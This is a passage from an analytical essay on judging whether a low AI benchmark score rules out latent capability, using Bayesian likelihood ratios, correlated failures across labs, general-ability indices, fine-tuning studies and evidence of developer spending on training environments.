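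A difficulty remains, because s is usually a judgement. Strevens reads the slogan differently, as saying that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, where objective evidence depends on likelihoods that are themselves objective. Anyone can measure the width of a net's mesh. But two forecasters might put the sensitivity of the same benchmark at 0.10 and 0.90, which would leave the first at 48% and the second at 9%, and the low score alone can't show which of them is right. The arithmetic forces a forecaster to be consistent, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a convenient s.

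The best protection is to name in advance a failure that would count as evidence against latent capability. For example, before the first test, a forecaster might write down that if the score is low, two weeks of harness work and 200 training examples would lift 80% of the remaining latent skills above T. If the model then fails the follow-up, the ratio is 0.20/0.98 and the probability falls from 48% to about 16%. The other 20% covers cases in which the same budget would have been enough if the engineers had spent it differently. The forecaster can't explain away the second failure by blaming the harness, because the 80% already allowed for that. Someone who can't name a test within their budget whose failure would take them below, say, 20% probably doesn't have a testable belief about this model.

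### When training for the test makes high scores less convincing

So far f has stayed at 0.02, which is reasonable if the hypothesis concerns one exact test and only luck, grading errors and leaked answers can produce a false high score. But people often use a benchmark to judge a broader ability, such as learning unfamiliar games in general. In that case, training on close imitations of the benchmark can greatly raise f.

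*ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting. It includes training a system on many imitations of the benchmark's games, or giving it a harness that contains strategies for the benchmark. Either can raise the score without improving performance anywhere else. Keeping the test games hidden doesn't prevent this if they resemble the imitations closely enough.

Suppose targeting raises s to 0.90 but also raises f from 0.02 to 0.30. The likelihood ratio for a high score falls from 45 to 3, and with a prior of 50%, the posterior falls from 98% to 75%. A low score weakens much less as evidence. Its ratio rises from 0.10 to at most 0.14, which raises the posterior from 9% to 12.5%.

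Failure can therefore be more informative than success in a heavily targeted domain, while success is more informative in a neglected one. A high score raised belief to 83% in the neglected domain and 75% in the targeted domain, even though the neglected domain's test was much less sensitive. This is because a model has few ways to do well at something nobody trained it for unless it has the skill.

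### Thirty per cent is not zero

Dividing scores only into high and low loses information. If T is 50%, scores of 0% and 30% are both low, but they may have very different implications. Estimating the probability of narrower score ranges under each hypothesis preserves more of this information. The next table does this for the targeted test whose setup blocks half of cases. The split of the low scores into two ranges is again illustrative.

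| Score | Probability if latent | Probability if not | Ratio | Posterior from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 10% to 49% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 50% or more | 0.45 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 96% |

A forecaster who hears only that the model scored below 50% should put the probability that it has the skill at 36%, as before. One who hears that it scored 30% should raise that probability to 75%, because on these assumptions models without the skill rarely score that high. The same result can therefore lower or raise belief in the skill, depending on whether it is reported as a failure or as a score of 30%.

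Whether a score of 30% justifies such a high ratio depends on what partial success requires. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets about 25%, so 30% is barely better than chance. ARC-AGI-3 gives more weight to the later levels of each game. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the second is worth 2/15. A model that solved only the first two levels of every such game would score at most 20%, so a model that scored 30% must have got further in at least some games.

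Differences between scores near zero can mean very little. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard, or its marking so strict, that models of quite different ability all score near the bottom. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Solving the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as a person adds 1/15 of 1/55, or about 0.12%, to the score. The gap was therefore equivalent to three or four opening levels, which the designers made deliberately easy and which even random play sometimes solves. A score five times as high does not show that Opus 4.6 was five times as likely to have the skill.

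A floor also makes it hard to see how close a model is to success. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games but use many more moves than people. Instead it found what it describes as a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as a human. If the skill works this way, a model just short of understanding most games could score almost the same as one that is nowhere near. On such a test, the absence of partial success is weaker evidence against latent capability than it would be on a test where scores climb gradually.

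### Why five labs are not five observations

Like Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, the best models from Google and OpenAI also failed that month, scoring between 0.1% and 0.5%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all these models together would treat each failure as a separate piece of evidence, which it may not be.

That would be right only if the models' failures were independent of one another, given the truth about the skill. The ARC Prize Foundation gave all four models the same system prompt and no tools or special harness. This made the comparison fair, but any fault in the setup was likely to affect every model.

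To see how much this matters, suppose that five labs' models either all have the latent skill or all lack it. Each has a 90% chance of showing a latent skill if the setup works, and there is a 50% chance that the setup blocks it. If each model had its own setup, with separate chances of a fault, five low scores would give a ratio of (0.55/0.98)⁵, or about 0.06, and the posterior would be 5%. If all five share one setup, the calculation is

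P(all five low, if latent) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.50

P(all five low, if not) = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The ratio is 0.55 and the posterior is 36%, the same to the nearest percentage point as after a single low score. The other four labs' results make it very unlikely that both the skill was present and the setup worked, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the setup worked.

Neglect can have a similar effect. If a domain is unprofitable for one lab, it is probably unprofitable for the others, so *a* may be low for all of them. The models are also alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models that shared a company or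 an architecture made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to agree in their errors even when they shared neither. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Some researchers convert correlation into an effective number of independent observations. A standard formula for N equally correlated observations is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. Correlation can be just as high between models from different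 companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The study suggests that overlapping training data and similar tuning and architectures may be responsible. At those values, five labs would provide about 1.2 or 1.3 independent observations.

These figures come from forecasting questions and shouldn't be applied directly to low benchmark scores. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the size of a correlation also depends on what counts as independence. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. By chance, they should both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions. But if each model gets 90% right on an easy half of the questions and 30% right on a hard half, the expected agreement is 70%, even if the models have nothing in common beyond the difficulty of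 the questions. Some apparent shared blind spots may therefore only reflect hard questions.

Evidence also conflicts on whether better models fail more alike. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinct failures in programming. Kim and colleagues looked at whether models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, while the programming study looked at whether their code failed on the same inputs. The programming measure is closer to what a forecaster needs, since it concerns whether failures coincide at all. On its scale, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, a pair of weak models scored 2.40 and the least similar pair of models scored 0.80, so even the least similar pair failed together more often than chance would predict.

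A forecaster with several low scores should therefore ask what the tests had in common. If models from five labs fail with the same harness in a domain that all five labs have ignored, the five failures deserve little more weight than one. If one lab had instead trained its model for the domain and tested it with the lab's own harness, that model's failure would probably deserve more weight than the other four combined.

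## Setting a prior from the model's general ability

The prior has so far mostly been 50%, chosen for convenience. A forecaster can usually set a better one by looking at the model's performance on other tasks. Suppose two models both score 12% on a test of railway timetabling. One is excellent at programming, mathematics and science questions, while the other is poor at everything. The first is more likely to have a latent skill at timetabling, but how much more likely depends on how strongly abilities correlate in language models.

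### Splitting a score in two

The usual analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Suppose models A, B and C score 20%, 40% and 60% on mathematics, and 30%, 50% and 70% on programming. On chess puzzles, A scores 25% and B scores 45%, both 5 points above their mathematics scores, so a reasonable prediction for C is 65%. If C scores 30% instead, its residual (actual minus predicted score) is −35 points. Because the prediction is based on the pattern shared across benchmarks, the residual is particular to C and chess.

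For larger tables, researchers often use principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied it to benchmarks created since 2023. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variation and gave fairly similar positive weights to many benchmarks, so it works like a measure of general ability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

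A few numbers also capture most of the variation in larger tables of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Two factors also worked best when the researchers hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, which is similar to the forecaster's task.

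Benchmark scores correlate partly because models have improved over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost any task, but this doesn't show that if one current model is better than another at mathematics, it is also better at chess.

The common factor may also have weakened. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the second figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks. With a table that small, the first component would typically explain around 60% even if the scores were random, so the 64% is weak evidence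 of how strong the factor is now. Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional.

The reason abilities go together matters more to a forecaster than the exact percentage. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in a contingent world, strong performance in the domains developers have worked on is weak evidence of what a model can do by default in one they have ignored.

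### Predicting a score from general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

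The slope affects how surprising a low score should be. The first ARC-AGI benchmark and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of ability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. So on a steep benchmark, a model can score much lower than one that is only slightly more able.

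Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version of this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average R² (the share of variation in actual scores that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so predictions for new ones would probably be somewhat worse. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* reports a related problem with methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a subset of its questions. These methods become much less accurate for models stronger than the ones used to fit them, which are the models forecasters most want predictions for.

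Residuals can also be stated in points of ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed but recalculates a model's ability from one domain alone. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have been above their general level in software engineering in most generations and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap shrank to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A domain shortfall may therefore disappear within a few generations, and it can reflect a developer's priorities as much as any limit of the models.

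However, the index estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, so if every developer neglects a domain, a benchmark in that domain looks hard and no model appears to fall short. For example, a formula fitted to the March 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have predicted almost zero for every frontier model, so none of their scores would have looked unusually low. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, as few models have done well on them yet. If all models score low, a forecaster should instead use the difficulty of a comparable benchmark in a domain that developers have worked on. Choosing one takes judgement, since tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

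### Ranking models after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, studied the effect of giving every model the same preparation. An earlier study of 56 models had found that training on more material resembling the test can lift a model above a better one. If unequal preparation makes benchmarks disagree about which models are best, they should agree more when every model is prepared the same way.

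Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, covered language understanding, common sense, general knowledge, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers first scored each model as released. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training questions, up to 50,000 of them. They made five passes through the data at each of three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

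Kendall's tau measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. After equal preparation, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed about 12% of model pairs on average, down from about 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

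| Measure | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation explained by the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

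A model's score as released can badly understate what it could do with some training. One example comes from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options. Qwen1.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, ranked about 50th of the 61 models as released, just behind a version of GPT-2 roughly one-fortieth its size. After both had the same fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 14th and the GPT-2 model about 57th.

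A further result suggests that fine-tuning revealed much of this order rather than creating it. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on documents written in 2025. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes them worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

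These results suggest an answer between the deep and contingent worlds. A model's default score in a domain depends a lot on whether its training covered that domain, but its score after a given amount of preparation depends mostly on its general ability. If that is right, general ability predicts latent capability better than it predicts default scores, and a low score before a model has had the same preparation as other models is weak evidence about what it could do with that preparation.

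The study is a limited guide to current frontier models. All its models have open weights and are small by today's standards, and they cover a very wide range of ability, which makes agreement easier. Each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples, which excluded domains without that much data. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, so the remaining benchmarks lean towards domains where training works. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples also exceeds most modest effort budgets.

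Finally, tau measures only order. Suppose equal preparation raises a strong model from 5% to 30% and a weak one from 4% to 10%. The ranking is correct, but if T is 50%, neither model has the latent capability. General ability can therefore identify the model most likely to reach a threshold without showing whether any model will reach it.

### When general scores predict badly

A study of open-ended tasks seems to suggest the opposite. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared base models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks, such as MMLU, with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades free-form answers to medical queries against detailed criteria. The correlations were weak, so the base models' knowledge scores were little help in predicting which models would give the best medical answers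 after training.

One possible reason is that the instruction-tuned versions had different amounts and kinds of training, whereas Zhang and colleagues prepared every model identically. But this can't be the full reason, because another test of the same base models predicted the scores well. Li, Ma and colleagues gave each base model pairs of answers, one that met all the grading criteria and one that broke some of them, and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy on this test correlated above 0.90 with performance after instruction tuning. The test also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B after both had reinforcement learning on HealthBench tasks.

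So the problem may lie more with knowledge quizzes than with the idea of general ability. On the answer-pair test, DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first or second of 16 models in all four domains: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. That again looks like a common factor, though Kimi-K2 was best at writing and GLM-4.5 at law and finance. A forecaster should estimate general ability from tasks that resemble the target in format. For open-ended advice, a model's record in legal advice and report writing is probably a better guide than its score on a medical quiz.

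*ARC-AGI-3* raises a more fundamental objection, that its two conditions for automating a domain (knowledge in the base model and exact feedback) also limit how far ability carries over from other domains. On this view, developers now train models on chains of reasoning instead of answers, but the resulting ability is still specific to the tasks trained on. The paper says human reasoning isn't limited in this way. If it is right, excellence at mathematics and programming is weak evidence of ability in a domain that lacks either condition, and averaging over many benchmarks hides the problem because most of them come from domains that meet both. GPT-6 Astra's later success on the foundation's own games would count against this view only if OpenAI had not trained the model on similar games.

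Experiments on transfer, in which training in one domain improves performance in another, suggest that the objection is too strong as a general rule but partly right. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a statistical bound on performance in all three of the other domains tested, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, on general questions. Training on database queries worsened the bound for mathematics by 4.0 points. These changes aren't directly comparable with changes in ordinary accuracy. Strength in mathematics may therefore justify a higher prior in other domains than strength in a narrow technical skill does.

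Skill also transfers better from open-ended tasks to exact ones than the other way round. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts, scored by a model of human preferences, greatly improved conversation and also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning, but the gains in conversation levelled off far lower. So a model that is very good at mathematics may well be mediocre at giving advice.

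The kind of training seems to matter even within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The models improved on four standard benchmarks that weren't part of the training, but only at the reinforcement stage. Gains on the trained task were also broad. Performance in real analysis doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field made up only 6.7% of the reinforcement-learning data.

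A model can also fail in a domain that resembles one it handles well. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned correct strategies for their training tasks, but those strategies changed and failed on harder versions with longer strings and more solutions to find. It also cites work in which strategies such as case analysis did carry over to new domains. To judge whether two domains are alike, a forecaster should therefore compare task length, answer form and the kind of reasoning required, as well as subject.

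### From general ability to a prior

A forecaster can combine this evidence in four steps.

1. Estimate the model's general ability without using the benchmark in question.
2. Predict its score on that benchmark.
3. Note the shortfall, if any, and set it aside.
4. Set the prior by judging how alike the domain is to domains where training has transferred.

For the fourth step, let t be the probability that general ability carries over to the domain. Let p₁ be the probability that the model would reach T within the effort budget if it does carry over, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. Then

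prior = t × p₁ + (1 − t) × p₀

The values of t below are rough judgements to start from.

| Domain | Starting value of t |
|---|---|
| Written problems with exact answers, similar in length and reasoning to mathematics or programming | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Open-ended professional work in a field the base model knows well | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Unfamiliar perception or interaction, little relevant data, no exact feedback | 0.1 to 0.3 |

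Take an imaginary model that scores 12% on the railway timetabling benchmark. Its general index, calculated from other benchmarks, is 150. Scores from other developers' models put the benchmark's difficulty at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21, the same as ARC-AGI. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

The shortfall is 60 percentage points. Under the formula, a model with an ability of about 136 would score 12%, so this model performed about 14 ability points below its general level. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The model may lack the skill, its developer may have neglected timetabling, or something may have gone wrong with the test.

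Now for the prior. Let T be 50%, and let the budget be two weeks of harness work plus 500 training examples. Timetabling is a written task with exact rules, and a program can check the answers, so it resembles mathematics and programming. But the timetables are longer than most training problems, which argues for the bottom of the range, so let t be 0.7. If ability carries over, a model with an expected default score of 72% should very probably reach 50% with some help, so p₁ might be 0.9. If it doesn't carry over, the budget might still be enough in one case in ten, so p₀ is 0.1. The prior is

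0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

With the same p₁ and p₀, an equally able model in a domain with a t of 0.2 would have a prior of only 0.26. The judgement about likeness matters more here than small differences in the index.

### Using the low score only once

That prior did not use the observed 12%, and must not, since the 12% enters afterwards through the likelihood ratio. If developers have neglected timetabling and the testers made little effort to elicit the capability, the illustrative ratio from the previous section is 0.92, and the probability falls from 66% to 64%.

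The size of the 60-point shortfall should affect the likelihood ratio, not the prior. The forecaster can account for it there by using a narrow score range instead of just "low". Suppose the forecaster instead concludes from the shortfall that timetabling can't be much like mathematics, and lowers t from 0.7 to 0.3. The prior falls to 0.34, and applying the ratio of 0.92 takes it to 0.32. The low score has now halved the forecaster's belief, although a ratio of 0.92 should barely have changed it.

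The same score can also enter the prior less visibly, through an index of general ability. Epoch AI calculates its index from as few as four suitable benchmark scores, so one very low score can noticeably reduce a model's estimated ability. If the index includes the benchmark in question, the forecaster should recalculate the index without it. The forecaster should also estimate the benchmark's difficulty without this model's score, because including the failure makes the test look harder and lowers the predicted score.

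The choice of benchmark can cause a different error. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention. A forecaster who searches 40 results for a model's worst one will probably find a large shortfall, much of which may be due to chance or a faulty setup. The forecaster should therefore calculate the likelihood ratio for the worst of 40 scores, which will usually lower belief in the capability less than the ratio for a benchmark chosen before anyone saw the results.

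## Estimating how much developers have worked on the domain

The timetabling forecast's final likelihood ratio of 0.92 was based on the assumption that developers had neglected timetabling. That assumption needs checking, because the ratio depends heavily on *a*, the chance that developer effort has already made a latent skill visible.

Labs rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders have to rely on public signs, all of which can mislead. Experiments in which researchers controlled how models were prepared show how much a wrong guess can matter.

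### What practice on the task does to a score

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that were prominent at the time, MMLU, which tests general knowledge with four-option questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems that take several steps. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began at about that time to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining. Such practices are examples of "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test. This isn't cheating, because it doesn't use the test questions.

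Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so a fair comparison has to hold that constant. The study did so with a regression:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how quickly accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score, on average, than older ones with equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If an older model scored 40% on MMLU, a newer one with the same computing power would score about 47%.

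The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, making three passes through about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, or about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, often rising ten points or more from chance level, as one would expect if the newer models had already had most of the practice.

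Newer models might still have differed in some other way, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of these models for one pass and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the gap. The researchers also used a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones based only on computing power and score. Its accuracy was 65% on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When the older models had first been trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy was about 52% on both, barely better than chance.

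So practice on the task is enough to produce a gap like the real one. This doesn't prove that practice produced all of the real gap, since developers keep most of their pretraining data secret. On two harder benchmarks, MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, the same fine-tuning removed only 19% and 33% of the newer models' lead. A mismatch in format may be part of the reason. MMLU Pro offers ten options, while the practice questions mostly offered four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

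For a forecaster, the most useful result is that models with similar scores near chance can differ in what they can do after practice. All the models in one older family, Pythia, did no better than guessing, so their scores didn't show whether making them larger had helped. After fine-tuning, they improved with computing power along much the same line as two more recent families. On MMLU, older models started to beat guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they started to beat it at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million.

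Much of the older models' disadvantage on MMLU came from being worse at the multiple-choice format. The newer models' lead nearly disappeared when the researchers stopped asking for a letter and instead checked which full answer the model gave the highest probability. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, which produced a large one. A chance-level score on MMLU was therefore weak evidence of how much an older model knew.

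However, 100,000 examples is far more than light fine-tuning allows, and training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a skill. The experiments show that a near-chance score can be a poor guide to how a model would perform after heavy practice, but not that a few hundred examples would have been enough. The scores are also out of date, as the newest of these models dates from 2024 and frontier models have long since mastered both benchmarks. But the equal-preparation study of 24 benchmarks described in the previous section found that the same mechanism applies more widely.

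### Preparing a model by choosing what it reads

Developers can also prepare a model for a test much earlier, by choosing which web pages go into pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured the effect. The method ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by how closely each resembles its best match among questions from a benchmark's training set. A fast classifier extends the ranking to the rest of the collection, and the model trains on the top 10% of the text.

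The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare methods. Targeting ten common benchmarks in this way matched the accuracy of the best existing filters with 35% to 55% of the computing power. Training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much computing power to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy rose modestly on nine of the ten benchmarks. At the largest scale tested, average accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 64.8% for an existing filter and 63.3% for no filter.

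Averages don't show how large an effect selecting pages for a narrow target can have. The models in the next table all have 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. They differ only in the target used to select the pages.

| Pages chosen to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA (factual questions) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 48.1% | 25.7% | 58.1% |
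| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 27.0% | 17.3% | 53.5% |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so one of these models scores close to chance and another scores respectably after equally long training. The weaker model may have no latent knowledge to bring out, because its training pages may never have contained the facts. If so, a modest amount of further work wouldn't raise its score much. Neglect in pretraining can thus lower the prior as well as *a*, so a low *a* alone doesn't make latent capability likely.

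This kind of effort is almost invisible from outside because it needs no contractors or special software. A lab can also do it without meaning to. If a team tries several filters and keeps whichever gives the best benchmark scores, it has targeted those benchmarks.

### Signs an outsider can see

The easiest sign to find is whether labs report the benchmark when they release models, since a lab that reports a score has a reason to raise it. According to ARC Prize (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results during 2025 on their model cards, the documents that accompany new models. But those results came from static grid puzzles, and a few months later all four labs' models failed at the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The earlier results were a poor guide to whether any lab had prepared for the new format. A missing score is also ambiguous, because a lab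 may have worked on a benchmark and left it out when that work failed. Labs' priorities also change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 gave no benchmark results for its chat models, at a time when developers of such models cared more about which answers people preferred.

Paying customers in a domain are another sign that developers have worked on it. In interviews for Epoch AI's newsletter, one founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Job adverts show some of this demand. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is good evidence that someone is working on law, but weaker evidence of how much, because an hourly rate doesn't show how many hours labs pay for.

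A large market doesn't guarantee that developers have worked on a domain. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations have at least one task with five or more benchmark questions, compared with only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, even though healthcare has many paying customers. Mercor sells training data and evaluations, so it benefits if people see gaps, and its map leaves out private benchmarks and those that models have already mastered. The contrast is still large. Owners of valuable software can also keep developers out. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Google has made products such as Gmail harder to copy for training.

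Answers that a program can check make training easier, but they don't guarantee it. A program can tell whether a model has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, yet the models of March 2026 still played badly. The lack of an automatic check also no longer implies that developers have neglected a domain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who produce training data, describes AI companies paying billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed grading criteria for work such as financial analysis and advertising copy. Developers can then train a model against these criteria, much as they train it against tests of its code.

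### Following the money

Purchases of reinforcement-learning environments are more direct evidence. Each environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people, who put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

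These sources agree fairly well on which domains get the most attention. Programming is in greatest demand. Mathematics is plentiful, though one interviewee thought it might be shrinking. Office work, including expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases, is growing quickly. Kourabi and Patel add that labs are expanding into biology, healthcare and finance, and that spending on photography, music and design has increased.

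How much developers spend is much less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated the company's actual spending in January at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold during 2026. Even if spending grew fivefold from $50 million, it would reach only $250 million, a quarter of $1 billion. The two figures may differ partly in what they cover, since the lower one concerns vendors of programming and computer-use environments. Wing VC also has a financial interest in the market, as it later helped to fund a company that builds these environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

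Mercor's revenue is a firmer number. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Those companies therefore spent roughly $560 million with one supplier in six months. But that total covers human-written data and evaluations as well as environments, and none of these figures divides the spending by domain. A forecaster can use them to rank domains roughly, but not to work out how much a lab spent on a particular domain such as accounting.

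Evidence of work on the domain also has to concern the lab that made the model, because heavy spending by one lab is weak evidence about another lab's model unless a vendor sells the same environments to both. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI buying copies of hundreds of websites at about $20,000 each, and Anthropic working with more than a dozen environment companies. But they estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing power on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it.

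The date of the work also matters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reported in October that a startup had raised money to simulate workplaces for AI agents. The funding may help to predict what models can do in 2027, but it is very little help in judging one released in July 2026. Some visible projects also fail. One worker in the 凤凰网 feature joined several hundred people writing questions and grading criteria, but the project stopped after two days and then ended for good.

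### When the model knows the test's conventions

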